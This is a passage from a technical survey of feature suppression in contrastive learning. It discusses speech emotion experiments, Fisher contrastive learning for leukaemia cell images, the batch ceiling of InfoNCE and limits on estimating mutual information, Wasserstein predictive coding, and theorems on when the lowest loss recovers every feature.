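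Tonmoy tested how well the model recognises spoken keywords and the emotion in a voice. In both tests, the model picks the text answer whose vector is closest to the clip's vector. Adding speech greatly improved keyword recognition but weakened emotion recognition. Tonmoy then trained the model further on one of two emotion collections, for about 2.6 passes in either case.

| Training | Keywords | Emotion |
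|---|---|---|
| Before adding speech | 13.3% | 34.8% |
| After adding speech | 89.4% | 21.1% |
| Then 7,442 acted clips | 84.5% | 50.8% |
| Or 29,428 clips with emotion in the captions | 92.9% | 21.0% |

The acted clips come from CREMA-D, in which 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences with six emotions. For the larger set, Tonmoy selected clips from existing audio collections whose captions mention an emotion or a vocal sound. One caption describes a man yelling with ducks in the background, and the model can match the clip to it by recognising the ducks. In CREMA-D, many negatives contain the same sentence as the anchor, so recognising the words is not enough to tell them apart. Tonmoy concludes that a contrastive model learns a feature only if it needs that feature to separate the negatives.

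The recovery on CREMA-D shows that the model could encode emotion, but more data is not always enough, since the larger set did not produce the same recovery. But each row is a single run, and CREMA-D resembles the emotion test much more closely than the larger set does, because both use actors speaking fixed sentences. The first drop in emotion accuracy may not be suppression, because captions that give only the spoken words don't contain the speaker's emotion, so emotion was not a shared feature of those pairs.

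Tonmoy therefore replaced the captions of the larger set with short labels such as "Speech with an angry tone, spoken by a person", which reduced 25,392 different captions to 16, and left the recordings unchanged. Over three runs, average emotion accuracy rose from 22.1% with the original captions to 31.0% with the labels, while keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%. On a second test with improvised speech, emotion accuracy rose from 20.4% to 22.3%. Emotion accuracy improved in every run on both tests.

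This is much stronger evidence, because the same recordings gave different results once the scene descriptions were removed. But the new captions also turn the task into ordinary training on emotion labels, as Tonmoy acknowledges, and their wording is closer to the test answers. The model might already have encoded emotion without aligning it with the right words. A linear probe on the audio vectors would show whether the new captions improved the encoding itself or its alignment with text.

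Tonmoy's explanation of which caption property matters is less convincing. In another experiment, he grouped clips with similar scenes into the same batch, and emotion accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 23.1% with random batches. He infers that captions must be identical, not just similar, and points out that exact duplicates are common in CREMA-D and rare in the larger set. But no feature of a recording can separate two identical captions, so duplicates alone would not train the model to recognize emotion. A simpler explanation is that emotion must be what distinguishes the captions that differ. The 16 new labels meet that condition, while captions grouped by scene still differ in many small details.

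### Fisher contrastive learning and leukaemia diagnosis

In medicine, the features that matter may be subtle and labelled examples scarce. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, propose a new loss for such data and a definition of suppression that depends on the features a user cares about. The user first chooses a family of target features h₁, …, h_q that carry information about which image a view came from. For an encoder f and an augmented image X, the error for target j is

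eⱼ(f) = min over a of E[(hⱼ(X) − aᵀ(f(X) − E f(X)))²]

This is the smallest average squared error that a linear combination of the encoder's outputs, with weights a, can achieve in predicting the target. The encoder suppresses features relative to the family if this error is above zero for at least one target.

The definition is very broad because it requires no rival feature and counts even a tiny error. It also treats a feature as suppressed when the encoder retains it only in non-linear form. Suppose two independent features S₁ and S₂ each take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the encoder outputs S₁ and the product S₁S₂. Multiplying the two outputs gives S₂ exactly, but no linear combination of them predicts S₂ better than a constant guess. The encoder therefore suppresses S₂ under this definition, but not under the stricter one by Robinson and colleagues, because the joint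 distribution of the two outputs changes with S₂.

The proposed loss treats the two augmented copies of each image as a small class of their own:

L = −ln tr[(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Σ_B]

Σ_W measures how far apart the two copies of an image lie, and Σ_B measures how far apart the averages for different images lie. The trace, tr, sums the ratio of Σ_B to Σ_W over all directions, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear map can exactly recover a selected set of features from the outputs of an encoder with the best possible score. One condition, which the loss alone does not enforce, is that the outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Their supplement shows that without this condition, an encoder can reach the best score by duplicating a strong feature and omitting a weaker one.

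They first tried the loss on artificial data with 18 coordinates, of which only two distinguished the two classes. The other 16 were random, but augmentation left them largely unchanged, so they could also help to identify the partner. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached 85.3% accuracy on the new encoder's vectors and 58.0% on SimCLR's, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is consistent with suppression, but it comes from one run, and an encoder with ten outputs could not keep all 18 coordinates separately.

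The medical test concerned acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that can quickly cause fatal bleeding but responds well to early treatment. Wu and colleagues pretrained encoders on 10,298 public images of white blood cells. They then trained the encoders further on labelled cells from 82 patients and tested them on cells from 24 others. Half of those 24 patients had this leukaemia and half had another acute myeloid leukaemia.

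| Method | Patients classified correctly | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher contrastive learning | 18 of 24 | 0.826 |
| VICReg | 17 of 24 | 0.799 |
| SimCLR | 16 of 24 | 0.715 |
| BYOL | 16 of 24 | 0.729 |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. The new method did best on both measures, but it beat SimCLR by two patients and VICReg, a method without negatives, by one. Wu and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals and call the evidence preliminary.

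Even a larger lead would not show that SimCLR had suppressed a diagnostic feature. The researchers named no such feature in the blood cells and did not measure the error used in their definition of suppression on these images. Further training also changed the encoders, so the diagnosis scores do not show what the pretrained vectors contained. On the five ordinary types of white blood cell, SimCLR's pretrained representation already gave 98.4% accuracy, against 99.4% for the new method. Label noise could also matter, because every cell inherited its patient's diagnosis whether or not it looked diseased. BYOL trains without negatives, so a shortcut cannot be sufficient just by separating positives from negatives, yet BYOL classified no more patients correctly than SimCLR. With so few patients, the difference between the methods could come from chance or from how easily each encoder adapts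 to a small labelled set.

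## How loose bounds on mutual information can hide features

The loose-bounds explanation of feature suppression relies on an inequality from contrastive predictive coding, I(X; Y) ≥ ln N − L, where N is the number of candidates and L is the average InfoNCE loss.

### The bound and its ceiling

For an anchor x, write r for the ratio p(y | x)/p(y) of each candidate y. An ideal encoder gives each candidate a probability proportional to its r. If r₊ is the partner's ratio and R is the sum of the negatives' ratios, the loss of this encoder is

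L = E ln[1 + R/r₊]

where E stands for the average over batches. The ratio of a randomly drawn negative is 1 on average, so R is about N − 1. Van den Oord and colleagues put this average in place of R and obtained

L ≈ E ln[1 + (N − 1)/r₊] ≥ E ln(N/r₊) = ln N − I(X; Y)

The last step holds because the average of ln r₊ over true pairs is the mutual information. No encoder can have a lower loss than the ideal one, so the inequality holds for every encoder.

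Replacing R with its average is an approximation. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) gave the first exact proof in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. Another exact argument treats matching as guessing the partner's position in the list of candidates. The position initially has ln N nats of uncertainty. The loss is at least the uncertainty that remains given the anchor and the candidates, so ln N − L is at most the information they provide about the position. That information cannot exceed I(X; Y), because the partner differs from a random draw only through its dependence on the anchor. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE estimates this information about the position rather than the mutual information between the views.

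Because the loss L is never negative, the bound ln N − L cannot exceed ln N, where N is the number of candidates, however much information the views share. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes this as a hard ceiling on the information that InfoNCE can establish at each training step. The ceiling is 4.16 nats for 64 candidates and 9.70 nats for the 16,383 candidates in SimCLR's batches of 8,192 photographs. It rises slowly, because each additional nat requires 2.7 times as many candidates, and a ceiling of 20 nats would require 485 million.

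The ceiling does no harm if the views share little information. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) uses batches of 1,024, which give a ceiling of about 10 bits (6.9 nats). That was enough to find a compact description of a physical system, but two views of a natural image are likely to share more than 10 bits.

### A feature with 256 values

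Suppose the two observations of a positive pair always share a feature with K = 256 equally likely values, and an encoder has learned that feature perfectly but nothing else. It can rule out every negative with a different value. If M negatives happen to have the anchor's value, the encoder cannot separate them from the partner, so the partner's probability is 1/(1 + M) and the loss for that anchor is ln(1 + M). Each of the N − 1 negatives has the anchor's value with probability 1/K, so the expected loss is

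E[ln(1 + M)], with M ~ Binomial(N − 1, 1/K)

The table gives the results for four batch sizes.

| Candidates N | Ceiling ln N | Loss L | Bound ln N − L | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.16 | 4.00 | 96% |
| 256 | 5.55 | 0.57 | 4.97 | 90% |
| 1,024 | 6.93 | 1.52 | 5.41 | 78% |
| 4,096 | 8.32 | 2.80 | 5.51 | 66% |

With 64 candidates, this one feature brings the bound to 96% of its ceiling. The scene's other features together can lower the loss by at most another 0.16 nats. With 4,096 candidates, about 16 negatives share the anchor's value, so the other features can lower the loss by up to 2.80 nats.

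A second shared feature, such as a player's position, might have 16 equally likely values that do not depend on the first feature. It carries ln 16, or 2.77 nats. An encoder that represents both features distinguishes 4,096 combinations. With 64 candidates, learning the position lowers the loss from 0.16 to 0.01, so the loss reflects only 0.15 of the feature's 2.77 nats. With 4,096 candidates, learning the same feature on the same data lowers the loss by 2.23 nats, from 2.80 to 0.57.

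When the ceiling is low, leaving out the position raises the loss only slightly, but it is still not optimal. Van den Oord and colleagues and Poole and colleagues both pointed out that the ideal scores do not depend on the number of candidates. If the scores can take any form and training continues to the exact minimum, an encoder therefore learns the same thing from batches of 64 as from batches of 4,096. In the example, about 22% of anchors still have a negative with the same value, and these anchors provide a gradient towards the position. Whether an encoder learns the position depends on how training uses the gradient from these anchors.

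### A limit from the number of samples

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a different kind of limit, which applies to any distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound on mutual information. Such a bound is a number computed from n sample pairs that, whatever the distribution, is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. If n is at least 50, this number is at most 2 ln n + 5 with probability at least 0.96, again for every distribution. For 50,000 pairs, that limit is 26.6 nats. Guaranteeing 100 nats would require about 4 × 10²⁰ pairs.

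A simpler companion theorem shows why. Mutual information is a special case of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose a procedure has complete knowledge of a distribution p but only n samples from a distribution q, and has to give a lower bound on the divergence of p from q. McAllester and Stratos constructed a decoy by mixing a little of p into q:

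q̃ = (1 − 1/n) q + (1/n) p

Every outcome is at least 1/n as likely under the decoy as under p, so the divergence of p from the decoy is at most ln n. But with probability at least one quarter, none of n draws from the decoy come from the p part, and the sample is then distributed exactly like a sample from q. A procedure that often returned more than ln n on samples from q would therefore often do so on samples from the decoy, where that answer would be wrong. If the procedure may fail with probability δ, it can exceed ln n on samples from q with probability at most 4δ. The theorem about mutual information uses a different decoy, which replaces a distribution's rare values with a limited set large enough that n draws will rarely repeat one.

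Both limits are logarithms, so they are easy to confuse. The batch ceiling comes from the InfoNCE formula and would exist even with infinite data, so averaging over a million batches of 64 would not raise the estimate above 4.16 nats. A different estimator can avoid this ceiling. The limit of McAllester and Stratos restricts what any estimator can guarantee for all distributions. It depends on the size of the whole dataset, so changing the loss or the batch size does not help. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information as a difference between two entropies, which gives no guarantee but produced realistic values in their experiments.

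### Less bias at the price of more variance

Poole and colleagues studied what happens when an estimator avoids the batch ceiling. One such bound, which they call NWJ after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, is

I(X; Y) ≥ E[f(x, y)] − e⁻¹ E′[exp f(x, y)]

Here f is the score, E averages over true pairs and E′ averages over random pairs. With the best possible score, the average estimate equals the mutual information. But because the second average contains an exponential, a few very rare random pairs with huge scores dominate it when the views share a lot of information. A small batch usually contains none of these pairs, so estimates vary widely between batches. InfoNCE estimates are steady but too low.

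Poole and colleagues also built a family of bounds between InfoNCE and NWJ, with a setting α that raises the ceiling from ln N to ln(N/α), where N is the batch size. For a batch of 64, α = 0.01 raises the ceiling from 4.2 to 8.8 nats. They tested the bounds with batches of this size on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors whose mutual information was known. The InfoNCE estimates levelled off at ln 64, while the NWJ estimates were often closer to the truth but noisy. On a harder version, in which they mixed and cubed the second vector's coordinates, α = 0.01 gave the best estimates. No method was both steady and accurate at high mutual information.

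In representation learning, a bound's gradient matters more than its estimate of the mutual information, so Poole and colleagues compared each bound's gradient with the true one in a simple model where they could calculate it. Bounds close to InfoNCE had more accurate gradients when the batch and the mutual information were small, and bounds close to NWJ had more accurate gradients when both were large, so the least biased bound is not always the best one to train on.

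Escaping the ceiling also did not ensure that an encoder captured every feature. Poole and colleagues trained an encoder with an NWJ-type bound on dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes that vary in form, rotation, size and position. The representation captured position and size but not rotation. They also added terms that made the representation smooth and its dimensions independent, and either could have removed the rotation, so this isn't a clean test of the ceiling.

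### Omniglot characters and the size of the dataset

The number of samples needed to guarantee a lower bound of I nats on mutual information grows exponentially with I. Ozair and colleagues therefore expected contrastive learning to lose features once exp(I) exceeded the size of the dataset.

They built a task in which they could set the mutual information exactly. Each observation combined several handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, each from a different alphabet, and its partner contained the next character of each alphabet. An alphabet of 55 characters thus adds ln 55, or 4.0 nats, to the mutual information. For the main test, they stacked the characters like the colour channels of an image. They trained fully connected networks with contrastive predictive coding on 50,000 pairs and used linear probes to identify the characters.

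| Characters | Combinations | Mutual information | Result of the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 4.0 nats | near-perfect |
| 2 | 2,860 | 8.0 nats | near-perfect |
| 3 | 137,280 | 11.8 nats | sharp drop |

The drop comes where Ozair and colleagues predicted it, between 2,860 and 137,280 combinations. It is less certain that the sample limit caused the drop. With three settings, the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, and each added character also makes the input more complex and requires the representation to hold more information.

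A network that handled the characters separately could learn all of them from 50,000 pairs, because the three alphabets contain only 155 letters altogether and each letter appears about 1,000 times. The theorem therefore does not imply that this task needs 137,280 examples. Its guarantee is distribution-free, so it excludes assumptions about the distribution, and handling the characters separately amounts to assuming that they are independent. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that these networks did not learn the separate characters once the pairs covered only part of the possible combinations.

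The results also don't follow the batch ceiling exactly. Two characters share 8.0 nats, and a batch needs 2,860 candidates for ln N to reach that value. With any smaller batch, the encoder learned both characters even though the bound could not reach 8.0 nats. But in a version with nine characters and 34.4 nats of shared information, the probes did better as Ozair and colleagues enlarged the batch, which leaves the sample limit unchanged. The higher ceiling could explain this improvement, as could the lower noise of larger batches, which is their explanation.

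### Wasserstein predictive coding

Ozair and colleagues suspected a further weakness in mutual information, which depends on whether two distributions differ but not on how far apart the observations are. If two images differ in one small detail, a powerful network can push their vectors far apart by exaggerating that detail, without learning any other differences.

Their alternative uses the Wasserstein distance. If a distribution is a heap of sand, this is the smallest average distance over which the grains have to move to form the other distribution. They define the Wasserstein dependency measure as the distance between the distribution of true pairs and that of random pairs. An equivalent formula searches for the score f with the largest difference between its averages over true and random pairs, but allows only scores that are 1-Lipschitz:

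|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ d(a, b)

Here a and b are two pairs of observations, and d is the distance between them, which the researchers calculate from raw pixel values. Two game frames that differ only in the digits of a clock are close by this measure, so their scores can differ only slightly. To score the partner well above the negatives, the encoder has to use more of the differences between the frames.

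The practical method, Wasserstein predictive coding, keeps the loss of contrastive predictive coding and adds the Lipschitz constraint. Ozair and colleagues enforce the constraint approximately, by penalising scores that change too steeply with the input. With more characters, the new method also got worse, but more gradually than the original, and it stayed better throughout. It reached its best result with batches of only 32. It was also consistently better on images of a coloured object in a room, seen from two angles. The gains were smaller on photographs of faces, where the network matched left halves with right halves and the probes predicted attributes of the person. The probe score rose from 0.85 to 0.87 with fully connected networks and from 0.82 to 0.87 with convolutional ones.

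Wasserstein predictive coding captured more features than contrastive predictive coding, even though its bound on mutual information is at least as loose. It maximises the same quantity over a smaller set of scores, so the maximum can only be equal or lower. The improvement fits the idea that constraining the scores stops a small difference from satisfying the loss on its own. However, the constraint also limits how much a small but important object, such as the ball in an Atari game, can change the score.

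### Tighter bounds with worse representations

A loose bound allows an encoder to miss features but does not determine which ones it misses. If a clock and a player's position each had 256 equally likely values, an encoder that encoded only the clock and one that encoded only the position would have the same loss and the same bound. The looseness of the bound therefore cannot explain why the whole-frame encoders in Boxing captured the clock much better than the boxers.

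In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the mutual information estimate has much to do with the quality of a representation. They cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, treated the two halves of each image as a positive pair, and tested how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier applied directly to the pixels was right about 85% of the time. With batches of 128, the estimate could not exceed 4.85 nats.

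The first experiment used an encoder that is invertible by design, so it cannot lose information. The true mutual information between the two representations therefore stayed constant throughout training, but both the estimate of it and the classifier's accuracy rose. The researchers then trained the same kind of encoder to make the classifier's task as hard as possible. The classifier became less accurate than one using raw pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum.

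Another experiment comes close to feature suppression. Tschannen and colleagues added the same random noise to both halves of an image, which made the noise a shared feature. Their encoder could discard information, but at first its output was nearly identical to its input. During training, the encoder became harder to invert and strongly weakened part of the noise, while the mutual information estimate and the classification accuracy rose. Keeping the noise would have given higher actual mutual information. Leaving out a shared feature was useful here because the noise was irrelevant to identifying the digit.

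The researchers also varied the critic, the part of the model that scores a pair of vectors. A small neural network as critic gave a higher NWJ estimate, and so a tighter bound, than a simple bilinear formula. But the representations trained with this network were barely better than raw pixels, while those trained with the bilinear critic were clearly better. A flexible critic can do some of the matching itself, which may explain why the encoder learned less. With InfoNCE, the estimates for all critics were close to the ceiling, so they could not show which encoder was better.

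Tschannen and colleagues trained convolutional and fully connected encoders to reach the same value of the bound on mutual information, either 2 or 4 nats. The convolutional encoders gave clearly better representations, although both types reached about 94% accuracy when trained on the labels. The architecture therefore affected what the encoder learned in a way that the bound did not reflect.

These experiments show that a high estimate does not guarantee a useful representation. They do not rule out that a low ceiling helps to hide features, because the probes tested only digit identity, which accounts for at most 2.3 nats, and the researchers did not check whether the encoders missed other features that the halves shared.

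Tschannen and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning is better understood as learning distances, with the partner close to the anchor and the negatives far away, which makes the choice of negatives central. The proof of the InfoNCE bound requires negatives to be independent random draws, and they showed that with dependent negatives the estimate can exceed the true mutual information. Yet dependent negatives can improve a representation. In the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, a linear probe identified 57.3% of phones when the negatives came from other recordings by various speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. The speaker's voice distinguishes the partner from most negatives in the first case but from none in the second, so the encoder probably had to learn more about the speech itself in the second case.

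### Later attempts to test the explanation

Researchers still disagree about the role of mutual information. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025) concluded from a theoretical analysis of CLIP-style models that contrastive learning with an optimised temperature maximises the mutual information between images and text. But this result concerns total mutual information and does not show which features an encoder learns from small batches or before training stops.

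Ryu and colleagues tested directly whether better estimates lead to better representations. InfoNCE learns the ratio r only up to an unknown factor, so its scores cannot be converted directly into an estimate of mutual information. They added "none of the candidates is the partner" as a possible answer to the matching task. This extra answer, which they call the anchor class (unrelated to the anchor observation), lets the model learn r itself. Averaging ln r over true pairs then gives an estimate of mutual information that can exceed the batch ceiling. In tests on Gaussian data, text and images of digits, with true values from 2 to 10 bits and batches of 64, this estimate was closer to the true values than any of its rivals.

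Adding the anchor class did not improve the representations. After training on the CIFAR-100 photographs with batches of 256, a linear probe reached 65.98% accuracy with InfoNCE and 65.74% with the anchor class. A related loss that scores candidates one at a time, instead of comparing many, reached 61.69%. Ryu and colleagues conclude that accurate estimation is not essential for good representations, but that having many candidates helps.

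This experiment is good evidence against the view that contrastive learning works because it measures mutual information well, but weaker evidence about feature suppression. The anchor class improves the estimate that researchers calculate from the scores, but the model is still trained to answer a multiple-choice question. The experiment therefore did not remove the saturation that may hide features, and its probe tested only for the class of the photograph.

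Other researchers have changed the training signal itself. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) proposes a different loss to escape what its subtitle calls the "log-K curse", the poor performance of InfoNCE in small batches. Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, split the matching task into parts. They hide some of the first view x to make a poorer version x′, for example by covering pixels, and use the identity

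I(X; Y) = I(X′; Y) + I(X; Y | X′)

The last term is the information that the full view adds to the poorer view x′. Each term has its own InfoNCE bound with a ceiling of ln N, so the sum of the two bounds can reach 2 ln N. The negatives for the second bound must fit x′ as well as the true partner does.

In the example with the 256-value feature, suppose x′ reveals that feature but not the position. All negatives for the second term then have the anchor's value, so the feature no longer helps to find the partner, and the loss of this term starts at ln 64, or 4.16 nats. Learning the position lowers it to 1.51, a gain of 2.65 nats, compared with 0.15 in the ordinary batch of 64.

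In practice, suitable negatives are hard to obtain. Sordoni and colleagues approximate them by giving more weight to ordinary negatives that fit x′. They report that the method captured more of the true mutual information in artificial data and learned better representations for images and dialogue. Because the method both raises the ceiling and makes the negatives harder, these gains do not show which change mattered. The method also depends on what x′ reveals. If the covered pixels include the clock, the clock is part of the information that x adds, and the encoder can again use it as a shortcut.

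## Why the lowest loss does not require every feature

An encoder can omit a feature even with unlimited negatives and a loss exactly at its minimum. A larger batch supplies more candidates and raises the ceiling on the mutual information bound, which should make the bound's looseness matter less, but it does not remove this problem. SimCLR and similar methods scale every output vector to length one, so the representations lie on a sphere, and a single feature may be enough to spread them over all of it.

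### The loss with unlimited negatives

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what InfoNCE becomes as the number of negatives grows. Let f(x) be the encoder's unit vector for x, τ the temperature, (x, y) a positive pair and x′ an unrelated observation. For large N,

L − ln N → −(1/τ) E[f(x)ᵀf(y)] + E ln E′[exp(f(x)ᵀf(x′)/τ)]

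where E averages over positive pairs and E′ over unrelated observations. The first term is lowest if the two vectors of every positive pair coincide, which Wang and Isola call perfect alignment. The second is lowest if the vectors spread evenly over the sphere, which they call perfect uniformity. An encoder with both properties has the lowest possible loss, whichever features determine its vectors.

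No encoder can have both properties on a finite set of photographs. Perfect alignment gives all copies of a photograph the same vector, so a finite set of photographs produces a finite number of points, which cannot cover a sphere evenly. The exact results below therefore assume an unlimited supply of different observations.

### Two features that can each fill the sphere

Robinson and colleagues used this limit to prove that an encoder can suppress a feature and still reach the lowest loss. They write an observation as x = g(z¹, …, zⁿ), where the features z¹ to zⁿ are independent and different combinations always produce different observations. An encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. They show that for any feature, one encoder that suppresses it and another that fully distinguishes its values both reach the minimum.

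The proof assumes that each feature is uniformly distributed on a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. An encoder that outputs feature k and ignores the rest gives both views the same vector and spreads its vectors evenly, so both terms of the loss are at their minimum. This encoder distinguishes feature k and, because the features are independent, suppresses all the others.

For a small example, suppose each frame shows a clock hand at a random angle θ and a player at a random angle φ around a circular field. Both views of a frame share both angles, and the encoder outputs a point on a circle. With a temperature of 0.5, five possible encoders compare as follows:

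| Output | Clock recoverable | Player recoverable | L − ln N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same point for every frame | no | no | 0 |
| θ | yes | no | −1.18 |
| φ | no | yes | −1.18 |
| θ + φ | no | no | −1.18 |
| Digits of θ and φ interleaved | yes | yes | −1.18 |

The last encoder writes each of the two angles as a binary fraction of a full turn and interleaves their digits. Its output contains both angles and still covers the circle evenly, though the angles would be hard to recover with a linear probe. The last four encoders also have equal losses in small batches, because once positive pairs coincide, the loss depends only on how the vectors are distributed.

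An on-screen clock has a limited number of readings, so it cannot fill a sphere exactly. How close it comes to the minimum depends on the temperature, because a cosine score must lie between −1/τ and 1/τ. Suppose a clock has 256 equally likely readings, and an encoder with 128 output dimensions places them at 128 pairs of opposite points, with different pairs at right angles. With unlimited negatives, the results are:

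| Temperature | L − ln N, clock only | L − ln N, even spread | Most that other features could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.979 | −1.984 | 0.006 nats |
| 0.2 | −4.55 | −4.90 | 0.35 nats |
| 0.1 | −5.53 | −9.61 | 4.08 nats |

At a temperature of 0.5, the default in Robinson and colleagues' experiments, encoding the clock alone brings the loss almost to its minimum. In the earlier example of a feature with 256 values, encoding the player's position could still reduce the loss substantially when the batch was large, but the scores in that example could take any value. With cosine scores, a high temperature can cause saturation that no increase in batch size will remove.

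Some models learn the temperature during training, but this does not remove the ambiguity for continuous features. According to *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025), the loss cannot distinguish among continuous representations that map both members of each positive pair to the same point, because the mutual information is unbounded for all of them.

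### Holding a feature constant

In a companion result, Robinson and colleagues consider batches in which the anchor and all candidates share some feature. Suppose every frame in a batch has the same clock reading, but the reading differs between batches. The clock is useless for finding the partner, so the encoder must use other features. When the loss is lowest, the vectors for each reading spread evenly over the sphere, so their distribution is the same for all readings and the encoder suppresses the clock. Van den Oord and colleagues came close to this situation in the speech experiments where they drew all negatives from the anchor's speaker.

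Forcing an encoder to learn other features this way has drawbacks. The encoder no longer represents the clock reading, which a later task may need. If several other features remain, the encoder may use just one of them to spread its outputs over the sphere and suppress the rest. It may also use a feature without making it recoverable. In the circle example, the output θ + φ separates all players in frames with the same clock reading, so it reaches the minimum, but no probe can recover φ from it without knowing θ. The result nevertheless led Robinson and colleagues to implicit feature modification, a training method that weakens the features an encoder already relies on.

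### Solutions with unused dimensions

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* that training can get stuck at a solution that uses only some of the output dimensions, even though a sphere with more dimensions has room for more features. They use a lifting operator, which lengthens a vector by adding zeros. The loss depends only on the inner products between vectors, which the zeros do not change, so the lifted solution has the same loss as the original. Its gradient is zero in every added coordinate. The best solution in 50 dimensions therefore becomes a stationary point in 500 dimensions, and the gradient does not move it into the unused ones.

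In the version published in 2023, Li and colleagues then prove that if the loss curves upwards in every direction around the original minimum, the lifted solution is a local minimum or a saddle point. This rules out only a local maximum. The distinction between a minimum and a saddle point matters because some small changes lower the loss at a saddle point, and the randomness of training can produce them.

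Lifting the circle example to an ordinary sphere gives a saddle point. The encoder that outputs θ places every frame on the equator. Suppose the encoder also moves each vector up by a small angle ε if the player is in the left half of the field, and down by ε otherwise. The two views of each frame still map to the same vector, but the vectors of different frames spread out more. With a temperature of 0.5, the loss falls by about 1.4ε². With unlimited data, the same step lowers the loss at any lifted solution if both views share a feature that is independent of everything the encoder has learned. Training can then lower the loss by adding the missing feature, provided the network can compute it, but the loss falls very slowly at first. A tilt of 0.01 radians lowers it by only 0.00014 nats.

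Li and colleagues also point out that the lowest possible loss hardly changes beyond about 200 dimensions. At a temperature of 0.5, going from 200 to 2,048 dimensions lowers it by 0.009 nats, while the same increase lowers it by 0.23 nats at a temperature of 0.1. An encoder that leaves most of its dimensions unused can therefore have a loss very close to the global minimum. Such an encoder would show dimensional collapse, whereas the feature-suppressing encoders in the proof by Robinson and colleagues fill the whole sphere. To move an encoder away from such solutions, Li and colleagues propose also training it to fill in hidden parts of the image.

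### When the minimum recovers every feature

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion from the same limit. They assume that a latent vector z contains all the features of an observation x = g(z), and that different latent vectors produce different observations. The latent vectors are uniformly distributed on a sphere. The partner's latent vector z̃ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere, centred on z:

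p(z̃ | z) ∝ exp(κ zᵀz̃)

A larger κ places the partner closer to the anchor. The encoder's output lies on a sphere of the same dimension as the latent one. With unlimited negatives, any differentiable encoder that minimises the loss then satisfies, up to a constant scale,

f(g(z)) = Az

where A is a rotation or reflection. A linear probe can therefore recover every coordinate of z.

The proof has three steps. First, in the limit, minimising InfoNCE matches the model's distribution of partners, which is proportional to exp(f(x)ᵀf(x̃)/τ), to the true distribution. Second, when the two distributions match, the inner products between representations are proportional to those between latent vectors, so the encoder preserves relative distances. Third, a differentiable map on a sphere that preserves relative distances must be a rotation or reflection, apart from scale.

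Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with ten-dimensional latent vectors scrambled by a random neural network. A linear regression on the learned representation explained 99.4% of the variance in the latent coordinates, compared with 67.0% for the scrambled observations and 99.7% for a network trained on the true values. They also rendered 250,000 images of an object, using ten known numbers per image to set its position, rotation, colour and lighting. Here the regression explained 96.7% of the variance when their assumptions held, 65.7% when they used the usual spherical output even though the latent space was a box, and 45.5% when they also made the positive pairs with ordinary image augmentations.

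### Why both results hold

The two theorems do not contradict each other, because they assume different features and different positive pairs:

| | Robinson and colleagues | Zimmermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Each one can fill the output sphere | All of them together fill the output sphere once |
| Positive pairs | Share every feature exactly | Differ slightly in every latent coordinate |
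| Encoder | Any measurable function | Differentiable |
| At the minimum | An encoder may keep or omit any feature | Every encoder recovers all latent coordinates |

The encoder learns which feature values are close together from the variation within positive pairs. Suppose the clock angle θ is the only feature, and both views share it exactly. An encoder that outputs 2θ gives opposite clock angles the same vector, but its outputs still cover the circle evenly and it reaches the minimum loss. If the partner's angle varies, doubling the angles also doubles the differences between partners. With κ = 1/τ = 2, L − ln N is −0.57 for the output θ and +0.22 for 2θ, so 2θ is worse than total collapse, which gives 0.

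*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) calls the necessary variation the diversity condition. For almost every anchor, the partner must have a chance of landing in any region of the latent space that has positive probability. The paper proves that if positive pairs share some coordinates exactly, an encoder that distorts the latent space can have a lower loss than any encoder that only rotates or reflects it.

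In the limit of Wang and Isola, the loss can even favour discarding a feature entirely. Suppose both views share a continuous clock reading but differ in the player's position. A perfectly aligned encoder must ignore the position, but it can still spread its vectors over the whole sphere by laying the clock readings along a curve that winds around it. With enough turns, the loss comes as close to its minimum as desired. The clock in Boxing has discrete readings, but it comes close to meeting this condition because its next reading is almost certain, while the boxers' movements are only partly predictable.

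In an experiment with latent vectors on an ordinary sphere, Zaliaduonis and colleagues held one of the three coordinates constant within positive pairs. The share of variance that a linear regression explained fell from 1.00 to 0.06 when the encoder received the latent vectors directly. It fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for three other ways of generating observations, and to 0.72 for a fifth, with large differences between runs. The low scores are consistent with the winding curve, from which a linear regression could not recover even the constant coordinate, but they do not prove that the encoders found one. Encoders with an architecture designed to invert the generating process scored at least 0.88 on the same pairs.

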